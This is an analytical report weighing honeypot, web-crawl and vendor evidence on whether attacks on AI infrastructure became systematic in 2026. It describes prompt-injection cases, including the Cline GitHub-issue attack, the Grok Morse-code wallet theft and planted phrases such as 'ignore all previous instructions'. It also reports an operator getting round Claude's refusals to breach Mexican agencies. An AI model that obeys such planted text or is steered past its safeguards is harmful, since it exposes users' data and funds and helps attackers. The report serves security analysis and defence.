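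The dates in Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* explain most of the disagreement. The flaw became public on 10 April, and the fix and the first requests both came on 15 April. The first requests therefore came five days after disclosure but less than a day after the fix, so "within a day of publication" is correct only if publication means the fix.

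Those first requests were also mostly harmless. Of the 569 that Zenity Labs recorded up to 24 May, 520 were identical checks sent on 15 April, which asked the gateway to run a line of code that returned a fixed value. Probing began five days after disclosure, but the first attempts at exploitation, with code that could break out of LiteLLM's restrictions and read its keys, came in May, at least three weeks after disclosure. Zenity describes this progression as a sign of a practised operation, but the later code came from different addresses and may have been sent by unrelated people.

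Zenity's decoys also caught people who wanted the model itself. In March, according to Zenity Labs, three operators used the decoys as free computing power for their own AI tools:

- One ran Strix, an AI agent that searches for security flaws, and directed it at a French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.
- Another loaded HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 hacking tools, but gave it no target.
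- The third connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex with instructions for reverse-engineering websites, then sent only test messages such as "hello".

Strix's standard instructions state that the agent has full authorisation to test its targets. Even a tester who actually had the auction site's permission would have no excuse for running the tool on a stranger's server. All three cases are misuse, but only one had a target, although Zenity's summary describes agents attacking live "targets".

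### What intruders did after getting in

The strongest evidence of purposeful attacks comes from *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study published by the cloud-security company Wiz in August 2026. It describes decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, the workflow builders Flowise and Langflow, and several other AI programs. Some let intruders run commands, so Wiz could watch what they did next.

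On LiteLLM, intruders read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory. Generic password-stealing malware searches files, so it would have missed this key, which wasn't stored in one. Whoever wrote the intruders' tool must have studied how LiteLLM works. Intruders also queried the gateway to find out which model was behind it. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on.

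Other intruders installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the server owner's expense. One of them, on a Langflow decoy, hid the miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator would be less likely to notice it. Several campaigns used the same mining pool, and the proceeds from attacks on two different programs went through the same intermediary.

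Wiz's account therefore contains every marker except speed, because it gives no times. Researchers sometimes copy attackers' methods closely, but they don't mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

Wiz doesn't report how many sessions, addresses or attackers it saw, so the cases it describes could be a large or tiny share of the traffic. Its evidence shows that purposeful attacks on AI software were happening in 2026, but without an earlier period for comparison, it can't show that they had become more common. Wiz also sells products that detect these attacks, which gives it a reason to lead with the most alarming cases.

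The evidence on prompt injection is weaker. Wiz reports that attackers sent agents text telling them to run a command that would contact the attacker's server. But Wiz didn't capture any of that text, and the prompt it prints is "a reconstruction" based on the commands that ran and on published techniques. An ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run code might leave similar traces. (These prompts would have gone straight to the agent, unlike prompts that attackers plant in web pages for a model to find.)

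Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), two University of Luxembourg researchers with no security product to sell, independently found a similar tool. For *InferD*, they ran a server that imitated fourteen AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026. Three addresses sent 601 requests to its LiteLLM decoy, each containing a program for stealing credentials. The program looked for about 80 settings by name, including those that hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It was designed to hide what it found inside an ordinary-looking MCP reply, a method Wiz also saw intruders use. Somebody was evidently maintaining the program, because a second version appeared three days after the first, with new parts for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of servers.

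### Most visitors only look

The credential thieves used only 3 of the 2,342 addresses that contacted Hammouchi and Lenzini's server, and sent 2.5% of the 24,192 requests. Most addresses (71%) sent a single request, and many of these belonged to known scanning services. The researchers also planted fake keys to see who would use them, and nobody did. They decline to draw conclusions about attackers in general from one server over eight weeks.

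*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern. It ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Of these interactions, 79% were only requests for information about the server or its models. Most of the prompts were simple sums, requests to repeat a word, and greetings.

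A few visitors tried to make the server run mining software, and others asked for files that normally hold cloud passwords. In 27 requests, visitors tried to create models with hidden instructions to beg users for money. In another 172 prompts, they told the model to pretend to be a more capable one, such as Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Elzer and colleagues don't say why, but a dishonest reseller would do this to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

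The apparent shift from probing in the winter to theft and mining in the summer may reflect a change in the decoys rather than in what attackers do. GreyNoise's winter sessions came from Ollama decoys, while the clearest thefts in the spring and summer involved LiteLLM, which holds keys worth stealing. The most comparable studies are GreyNoise's and the later one by Elzer and colleagues, since both used Ollama decoys. Visitors to both sets of decoys mostly asked trivial questions to find out what was there. Elzer and colleagues also recorded mining attempts, which GreyNoise doesn't mention, but GreyNoise wrote up only two campaigns and may have left others out.

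### What the totals measure

A few visitors dominate almost every total:

| Study | Total | A large contributor |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses: 88%, if they are part of the total |
| Cohen and Fogel | About 35,000 sessions | One group looking for MCP servers: 60% by late January |
| Zenity | Nearly 10,000 attempts | One key-stealing tool: about 27% |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 24,192 requests | Five networks: 61% |
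| Elzer and colleagues | 290,887 interactions | One address at one decoy: 22% |

These totals depend more on how visitors configured their software than on how many attackers there were. For example, Zenity Labs' request counts for three of the key-stealing tool's addresses are 159, 106 and 53, all multiples of 53. The tool probably sent a fixed batch of requests each time, so a different batch size would have changed the total even if the number of attackers and victims stayed the same.

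The choice of decoy also affects how much traffic is recorded. Elzer and colleagues ran a simple decoy and a more elaborate one that remembered each visitor, placing a copy of each with a cloud provider and on a university network. Over the same 84 days, the simple decoy in the cloud recorded 156,169 interactions, while the elaborate one at the university recorded 20,465. An operator who replaced the university decoy with the cloud one would see recorded traffic rise more than sevenfold. The number of visiting addresses varied less. The two simple decoys recorded more than twice as many interactions as the two elaborate ones, but from a similar number of addresses (1,799 compared with 1,859).

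It is unclear what GreyNoise's prompt counts measure. The counts for the five most common prompts in the New Year campaign add up to 88,570, but the campaign had only 80,469 sessions. Either some sessions contained several prompts or the counts include other visitors.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors attacks across the internet, has the closest thing to a long-running record. The public vulnerability database GCVE reports that Shadowserver's honeypots recorded attempts to exploit CVE-2024-6587, the LiteLLM flaw behind the key-stealing campaign, from August 2024 to September 2026, including 37 connections on 6 September 2026. A single daily figure can't show a trend, but the starting date means that people were probably attacking LiteLLM about sixteen months before the supposed shift of January 2026.

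GCVE gives this evidence only 70% confidence, and the first sighting came three weeks before the flaw was officially published. Someone may have known about the flaw early, or the sensors may have matched general SSRF attempts that weren't aimed specifically at LiteLLM.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

In 2026, CISA added at least two LiteLLM flaws to KEV, its catalogue of exploited flaws, which has a stricter standard for inclusion than a honeypot log. It added CVE-2026-42208, which exposes the gateway's database, on 8 May, according to The Hacker News. In June it added CVE-2026-42271, which some of the miners in Wiz's study used. Wiz says outside researchers have linked a ransomware group called Qilin to that flaw.

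Two entries for a single product can't establish a yearly trend for AI software. The catalogue also omits CVE-2024-6587, according to GCVE, despite two years of recorded attempts and the thousands of requests that Zenity saw.

The known delays between disclosure and first attack vary widely:

| Flaw | First recorded activity | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI (agent framework) | Within 4 hours | Scanning |
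| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Within 36 hours | Attempts to read the key database |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | 5 days | Harmless checks |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | At least 3 weeks | Working code for theft |

The available dates give only a rough idea of how long attackers took to exploit Flowise. The flaw in its CustomMCP settings has a 2025 CVE number, and OWASP lists it as actively exploited in a round-up that begins in January 2026, so the delay could have been weeks or months.

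A list like this overstates how quickly attackers typically exploit a flaw, because security companies write about the fastest cases and rarely about flaws that nobody attacks for a year. To measure the typical delay, someone would have to follow every AI flaw published in a given period, including those that attackers ignored.

Attackers also exploit non-AI software quickly. The Hacker News quotes the security company Sysdig, which calls the delay in the 36-hour case "consistent with the broader collapse" in the time attackers need. Sysdig was impressed that the attackers knew the exact names of LiteLLM's database tables although nobody had published a working exploit. That took some preparation, but anyone can look up the names because LiteLLM is open source.

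The amount of traffic doesn't clearly show that attackers single out AI either. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a decoy server for medical images that received 3,425 requests in nine months, or about 12 a day. The quietest of Elzer and colleagues' Ollama decoys received about 240 a day. But medical imaging is an obscure target, and the decoys in *Descriptor* recorded tens of thousands of attempts on telephony, remote login and Windows file sharing. Scanners seem to have added AI servers to the services they routinely look for.

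### The attack that no decoy saw

The most damaging known attack involving LiteLLM in 2026, by TeamPCP in March, came through the software's build process rather than an exposed gateway. According to Hake Hardware, a channel that summarises security news, the attackers got in through the Trivy scanner, which LiteLLM's developers ran in the automated process that builds and publishes their software. Companies then installed the backdoored versions of LiteLLM themselves, in what looked like a routine update.

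This was systematic exploitation by almost any standard, but honeypots only record attackers who contact them, and in this case the victims initiated the contact. Hammouchi and Lenzini list supply chain attacks among the things their decoy can't observe. Activity on every honeypot could therefore have stayed low in a month when LiteLLM's users suffered serious harm.

The attack is weaker evidence that attackers are growing more interested in AI. TeamPCP targeted many kinds of developer tools, and it may have chosen LiteLLM mainly because so many companies install it and keep valuable keys in it.

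### Old crimes on new servers

Criminals were mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers and stealing cloud passwords long before anyone exposed a language model to the internet, so most of these attacks may be the same crimes extended to AI servers.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Attackers using the two addresses GreyNoise reported had also tried to exploit hundreds of flaws in other software, and the SSRF campaign over Christmas also targeted connections to Twilio, a text-messaging service. On its AI decoy, Akamai caught a program that opens a back door and installs a cryptominer, which would be useful to an attacker on almost any server. Vulners' *CVE-2024-6587* lists a March 2025 news report under the LiteLLM flaw. The report describes attackers using more than 400 addresses to exploit several SSRF flaws at once, apparently including the one in LiteLLM.

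Some attackers had invested time in attacking AI systems specifically, which the sceptic's view doesn't explain. Reading LiteLLM's master key from memory is useful only against LiteLLM, and a shop that resells model access needs a supply of it. The operator who ran Strix on Zenity's decoy wanted a language model, so an ordinary hijacked server would have been no use.

Whether the thieves are new to crime or only new to AI matters little to someone who runs an exposed gateway, but it affects PointGuard AI's claim that attackers are "pivoting" from curiosity to exploitation. If established criminals have started to attack AI servers, the purposeful share of attacks could rise even if no curious experimenter has turned to exploitation. None of these studies follows a group from harmless experiments to theft. The closest case is the address that appears in both GreyNoise's and Pillar's data,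 but it had a record of attempts to exploit other software before it began sending models a question about how many states there are.

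## Is prompt injection on the web mostly experiment or attack?

Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for planting instructions to an AI model in content it will read, such as a web page. An assistant asked to summarise the page may treat the planted text as an instruction from its user. This text is easier to interpret than the activity a decoy server records, because its author has to spell out what the model should do, while an analyst has to infer why a visitor to the server acted as they did. Public archives keep copies of billions of pages, so researchers can look for planted instructions without waiting for a victim to report an attack.

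The wording of an injected prompt shows what its writer asked for, but not whether they expected or even wanted it to happen. A line telling an AI assistant to delete every file could come from a saboteur or a bored programmer.

### Google's search of the archived web

Google published the best-known search of this kind on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. They first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's model Gemini then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and assessed whether it was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

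The planted text fell into six categories:

- pranks, such as a hidden request to change the assistant's tone
- guidance for AI summaries, such as a request to add context for readers
- search manipulation, in which a business asks AI assistants to recommend it
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts at destruction, such as commands to delete all the files on a user's machine

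Google labels only theft and destruction as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and its example was a website author's experiment. Researchers published more advanced ways of extracting data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. The people who wrote the injected text were mostly individuals who seemed to be "running experiments or pranks".

Google sells assistants that read web pages, so it has an interest in a reassuring result. But in the same post, Google predicts that attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication, based partly on a rise it measured.

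### A 32% rise from an unknown number

Google ran its search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Few other measurements span January 2026, when PointGuard AI saw attackers change their behaviour. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the 32% could represent a few more cases or many.

If Google found 25 malicious texts in November and 33 in February, chance could easily produce the rise of eight. Assuming that the texts appear independently, the standard deviation of the difference is √(25 + 33), or about 7.6. If it found 2,500 and then 3,300, the standard deviation is only about 76, and a rise of 800 is far too large to be chance.

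Even the larger numbers could be misleading, because planted texts don't appear independently. A site owner can quickly create hundreds of them by adding one line to the template for every page. The snapshots also differ in size. One with 3 billion pages should contain about 50% more planted text than one with 2 billion, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

The category is also a poor measure of purpose, because Google classified texts by the instructions they contain. Google thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking, including those who asked for destruction, so part of the rise may be nastier pranks. Google also doesn't report growth for the other categories. If pranks and search manipulation grew by 50% over the same three months, the malicious share of planted text fell.

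### Who plants text, and what they ask for

Academic researchers Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published the missing absolute numbers, for a slightly earlier date, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches, of which reviewers confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

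The researchers found another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. One instance can have several objectives, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Objective | Instances | Share of instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
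| Protecting data from reuse | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which makes more than half of the instances look like attacks. But nearly all of the disruptive text is just a request for useless output, such as a list of random numbers. The host counts also suggest a defensive motive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruptive text and 1,795 have text that protects data, so at least 1,617 have both, or 87% of the hosts with disruptive text. Most of their owners probably wanted to disrupt scrapers, which are programs that copy web content in bulk.

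Attempts to do serious damage are rare. In 157 instances (1%), the aim was to make an AI system run commands, such as one that deletes a database. Of the thirteen attempts at theft, nine targeted only the model's system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) and four targeted secrets.

The clearest attempts at gain are in the reputation category, a tenth of the instances, where authors ask for positive reviews, product recommendations or a favourable verdict on a job candidate. These requests have a commercial purpose, though it would be an exaggeration to call a spa that asks for a good review an attacker.

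In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the instances on their own sites. Another 18% came from people who posted content, such as job adverts, on someone else's platform, and fewer than 2% came from visitors' comments. So there is little sign of outsiders planting text on other people's websites, although a scammer who runs a fraudulent site also counts as its operator.

Most of the planted text is also older than the supposed shift. Khodayari and colleagues found Internet Archive copies from about October 2024 for 8,620 of the 9,676 pages, and 66% of those copies already contained planted text. The comparison leaves out pages whose owners removed the text before October 2025, so it doesn't show that the total grew by half in a year. Such removals are probably common, since about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements were gone when the researchers checked again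 in January 2026.

### How often models obey

Systematic exploitation requires techniques that work, and most of this planted text fails. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different planted texts, showed 13 models the page around each one in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models obeyed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

The highest rate for any group of models was 8%, among small models that received the page as plain text. Converting the page removes the formatting, so a model can no longer tell that the author had hidden the sentence from human readers. Models obeyed least often (0.2%) when they received the server's raw response, partly because 26% of those trials ended in an error, usually caused by input that was too long.

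The trials covered summaries, not agents that can send email or spend money. A low success rate can also produce many successful attacks if thousands of agents read the same page.

Text written for a particular system can work much better. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test by Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. An instruction hidden in emails hijacked every run of a summariser that had no safeguards. The low rates on the open web may therefore reflect a lack of effort by the people writing the injections as much as the models' defences.

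### What shared wording shows

Prompt injections on the web often reuse the same sentences. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instances in their study into 363 templates of nearly identical wording, and 54 of those templates account for 95% of the instances. Forcepoint also noticed repetition, and Sewani argues in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that shared templates suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

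But much of the repetition happens within single sites. Khodayari and colleagues list the ten templates that appear on the most pages. Eight of them account for 44% of all instances but appear on at most 38 hosts in total. One template is an instruction to send users to a particular website, ending with "Stop here". Sewani found text on kassoon.com with the same instruction and ending, and calls the technique one of the most widely deployed. But in Khodayari and colleagues' larger study, that template appears 1,262 times, all on one host.

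Repeated wording across sites also has an innocent explanation. "Ignore all previous instructions" is the standard example in articles about prompt injection, so people trying it will copy the phrase. Sewani also found his pages by searching for four such phrases, which guaranteed that their wording would overlap.

Prompt injection can be organised without being exploitation. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, usually once on each. Its counts almost match those for a non-standard server header called X-LLM, which suggests that a single operator or a shared server configuration produced nearly all of the instances. The template is an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed message indefinitely, which would be a nuisance to people running scrapers but wouldn't make anyone money.

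A shared bank account would be better evidence of coordination than shared wording. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two websites, perceptivepumpkin.com and shiftypumpkin.com, with the same request for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. One person probably runs both. Khodayari and colleagues say their own data doesn't show coordination, although they think the repeated templates are a sign that the practice is becoming routine.

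### The cases that security companies picked out

Several of Sewani's ten cases look less malicious than their labels. He classifies one page as an attempt to steal API keys, but its author also tells models not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Another site's owner invokes copyright to stop AI tools from answering questions about the page, and suggests a poem about corn instead. A third author wants summaries to credit him by name and to mention cows. The case Sewani considers most sophisticated is a comment that tries to make models refuse to answer. He interprets its author's label, "AI funnies", as a disguise, but the comment seems more likely to be a joke.

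The $5,000 request is also on Sewani's list, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice. He argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions rule out a probe. A prankster could have typed the same line, but the account's owner would have received real money if an agent had obeyed.

Unit 42's report, which VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates to 3 March 2026, contains the clearest example of criminal intent. A scam page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 advertises "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its creator hid 24 instructions in the code, all meant to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. The creator used invisible text, several languages and encoded characters, evidently hoping that at least one version would get through. However, Unit 42 knows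 of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

Unit 42 describes twelve further cases, four of which try to make an agent spend money. That share reflects which cases make a good report more than how common such attempts are on the web. Attempts at unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of all the planted text that Unit 42 detected. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages cover.

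Some news coverage claimed more than the evidence showed. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems". Both companies found prompt injections on live websites, but neither reported an AI system that followed them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more careful, noting that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

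### Two attacks that worked

At least two indirect injections had real victims in the first half of 2026. The AI Incident Database has an entry for each.

Cline makes a coding agent. In December 2025 the company arranged for Claude to read every new issue (a bug report or request) that people submitted to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude could also run commands, so anyone who could submit an issue could try to give it orders, as Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains on Cline's behalf. The attack then went as follows:

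1. On 28 January 2026, someone submitted an issue whose title told Claude to install a package.
2. The package ran the attacker's code, which planted files in temporary storage that Cline's nightly release process also used.
3. When the release process loaded those files, the attacker obtained the token for publishing Cline's software.
4. Cline tried to cancel its tokens on 9 February, but deleted the wrong one.
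5. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent.

The altered version was available for eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though these may not have been to 4,000 different machines. Rizwan says that no user data was stolen and no malicious code was delivered.

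This was a serious breach, but it may have been intended as a demonstration. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the issue to an account that had just tested a project another company opens to bug-bounty hunters. Bargury concluded from this and the harmless payload that the evidence fits a security demonstration. Even so, no ordinary bounty programme would allow a hunter to install software on strangers' computers.

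According to Bargury, the attacker copied the title's wording from tests by Adnan Khan, a security researcher. Khan had found the flaw and tested it on a public copy of Cline's code while he waited for the company to answer his report. The same template therefore appeared in two places without any organised group behind it.

The other attack had a clearer motive. In early May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

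The author had deleted the post by the time journalists looked for it, so CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on other people's accounts of the wording. Most of the money was returned, according to TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*. The incident was theft, at least at first, but a single theft isn't systematic exploitation.

Demonstrations of prompt injection are easier to find than victims. Forcepoint's email test and three attacks on AI browsing agents (AutoJack, BioShocking and PleaseFix) make four demonstrations from 2026, and a full count would surely be much higher. Unit 42 also sees a gap between the severe attacks researchers have demonstrated and the "limited, opportunistic manipulation" it has observed in practice. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because researchers publish their successful attacks while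 companies have little reason to publicise their leaks.

### What a web archive can't show

A search of Common Crawl would probably miss both successful attacks. The archive leaves out most social media, including X. The GitHub issue that compromised Cline was open for about five minutes before the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error". Bargury recovered the original from a separate archive of GitHub activity.

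A search of public web pages also can't reach email and private documents, which are obvious places to attack an office assistant. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attackers can plant instructions in the data Gemini uses to answer a question, possibly without any action by the user. CrowdStrike counted more than ninety organisations with malicious prompts in their AI tools during 2025, based on its own observations. A search of public web pages would probably have missed most of those cases.

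A website can also show AI agents a different version of a page than it shows everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. The method also misses instructions in images, and some that are in other languages or disguised wording.

Google and Khodayari and colleagues both began their searches with phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which probably makes the people who plant injections look more amateurish than they are. Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, call that phrase the most common cliché in popular accounts of the technique. They work on detection for an email-security company, which has an interest in making the problem look difficult, but a careful attacker would indeed avoid a phrase that any simple filter can catch. The finding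 by Google and Khodayari and colleagues that pranks, protests and promotion outnumber theft is convincing for planted text with undisguised wording, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who email a single chosen company.

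## Do attackers now use AI routinely, and does that support the claim?

PointGuard AI's claim is about attacks on AI workflows. Security companies publish many reports about criminals who use AI, but those reports don't by themselves show a shift in attacks on AI. Criminals could routinely use chatbots to write fake bank emails without ever attacking an AI system.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) also separates attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. Sophos, which sells security software and services, argues that the two need different defences, because using AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, while attacks on AI exploit the trust that companies place in AI tools and their suppliers.

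The word "experiment" also has a different meaning in reports on attackers' use of AI. In PointGuard AI's sentence, the experimenters are curious people who are later replaced by exploiters. In the reports, they are often spies or thieves trying out a new tool. An intelligence service that tests whether a chatbot can debug its malware already has a purpose, which doesn't change once the tool works.

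### Google's reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group can see what suspected hackers ask Google's model Gemini, and it also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its report of 29 January 2025 found that state-backed hackers used Gemini mainly for common tasks such as research and writing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI* (2025). TechTarget adds that the research covered activity in 2024 by groups from more than 20 countries, and that none of those groups found novel techniques by using Gemini.

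Google Threat Intelligence Group published its first *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2025, followed by editions on 12 February and 11 May 2026. A member of Google's team calls the May report the second-quarter edition in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* followed on 8 September, and Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) identifies it as the third-quarter edition. The latest is *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, dated 16 November.

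| Report | Experiment | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | State-backed groups try Gemini for hacking, with little success | Everyday help with research, code and translation |
| November 2025 | Two malware families that call a model while running | Three malware families with AI features, one of them used by Russian state hackers against Ukraine |
| February 2026 | A malware family probably at the proof-of-concept stage; growing interest in AI agents | Research on targets, phishing, coding help |
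| May 2026 | Many of the uses of AI to disguise malware | Agents directed at two East Asian companies; an exploit, probably developed with AI, that criminals planned to use widely |
| September 2026 | A China-linked group's attempt to build a hacking framework | Theft of thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| November 2026 | Agent software that attackers built themselves | Several groups using open-source agents in intrusions; one system that finds and exploits flaws unaided |

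Attackers' tools improved over this period. In February, Google described attackers' interest in agents, and by November several groups were using them in live intrusions. But the entries are single cases or malware families, so they don't show how common any of this was. The two experimental families of November 2025 were also less threatening than they sound. Google Threat Intelligence Group said PromptFlux couldn't yet compromise a device, and Sophos said PromptLock was most likely an academic demonstration.

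The November 2026 finding is narrower than some of its coverage. As quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, makes a broader claim. The system, called exploit_agent, turns newly published software fixes into attacks. Somebody still had to set it up, and the same server held separate scripts for other stages of an intrusion. In a comment in one of the configuration files, the operator called the project, the most advanced operation in the series, a "pilot".

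### Seven announcements of a new phase

Mandiant and the security company Check Point also announced that attackers had moved on from an earlier phase, in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Here are their announcements alongside Google's:

| Published | By | The move | When it happened |
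|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Google | From productivity aid to malware in active operations | Within the past year |
| 9 March 2026 | Mandiant | From experimental use to "full operationalization" | 2025 |
| 11 May 2026 | Google | From "nascent" operations to "industrial-scale" use | Still under way |
| 26 May 2026 | Check Point | From development and planning to live operations | March–April 2026 |
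| 14 July 2026 | Check Point | From "assistant to operator" | No date |
| 8 September 2026 | Google | From simple prompts to AI built into attackers' work | The past quarter |
| 16 November 2026 | Google | From human direction to none, for some attacks | The past quarter |

These can't all be the same change, since the dates run from 2025 to the autumn of 2026. Malware that queries a model appeared in a live operation in June 2025, a criminal used AI to run much of an intrusion the following winter, and the first attack system with no human in the loop became known in late 2026.

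But the companies describe these events in terms that could fit almost any period. Check Point's digest dates the move to live operations to March and April 2026, although one of its main cases ended in mid-February and another had been running since September 2025. Google wrote in September 2026, as quoted by Gizmodo, that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" over the past quarter. Ten months earlier, Google had already reported malware that queries models automatically, and in May it had reported attackers using agents.

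Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group also disagree about late 2025, even though both belong to Google. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "continuing experimentation" with AI-enabled malware and no breakthrough by state-backed groups. Less than four weeks later, Mandiant wrote that 2025 had brought full operationalization. In its timeline, Mandiant lists the discovery of PromptFlux under "operationalization" but calls the malware experimental.

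Announcements based on the same evidence can also differ. In its November 2025 report, Google wrote that attackers were "deploying" novel AI-enabled malware. In a short summary of that report, it wrote that they were "experimenting" with novel AI-enabled operations. *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, which Joyce wrote as a Google vice-president, uses both words ("experimenting with deploying") and then describes a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup".

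All three companies sell protection against these attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* also promotes the company's AI defence product. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was more restrained about the same findings in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He says attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

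### The main cases, and how they came to light

The best evidence of what attackers do with AI comes from a few well-documented operations:

| Case | Scale and outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 targets; Claude Code automated 80–90% of the campaign | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service |
| Mexican government breach, December 2025 to February 2026 | Nine agencies; tax, civil registry, vehicle and patient records | Records on the attacker's rented servers |
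| Bissa Scanner, from September 2025 | More than 900 confirmed compromises | A server the operator left exposed |
| EvilTokens, a phishing service for sale | Takes over email accounts and drafts payment fraud | Disclosure by the security company Sekoia |
| STAC6994, May 2026 | Nearly 80 malware modules; the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data | A device the attacker ran inside a customer's network |
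| Credential theft, spring 2026 | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Mandiant's investigation of a compromised organisation |
| exploit_agent, autumn 2026 | Data from an unstated number of victims; apparent interest in French websites | A server the operator left exposed |

In every case, the attackers used AI mainly against ordinary targets, such as government records, email accounts and websites. Bissa Scanner's operator also looked for keys to AI services.

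Four of the seven cases surfaced because attackers left their records or equipment where others could examine them. Check Point Research says attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers exposed every operation in its digest, and victims' own defences exposed none. The known cases are therefore an unusual sample, which would probably not include a careful criminal who runs a model on private hardware and secures the server.

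According to Check Point, independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign because Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring and published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the account. Sophos accepts the campaign as the closest case to autonomous operation on public record, but considers it an anomaly rather than part of a trend.

The Mexican breach is much better documented. Check Point reports that a single operator sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, from which the AI executed 5,317 commands. Check Point counts nine compromised agencies up to mid-February, while The Hacker News's count of six compromised entities stops at 4 January. Claude refused at first, but the operator found a lasting way around its safeguards. The operator also had GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data, and used the results to direct Claude's further work.

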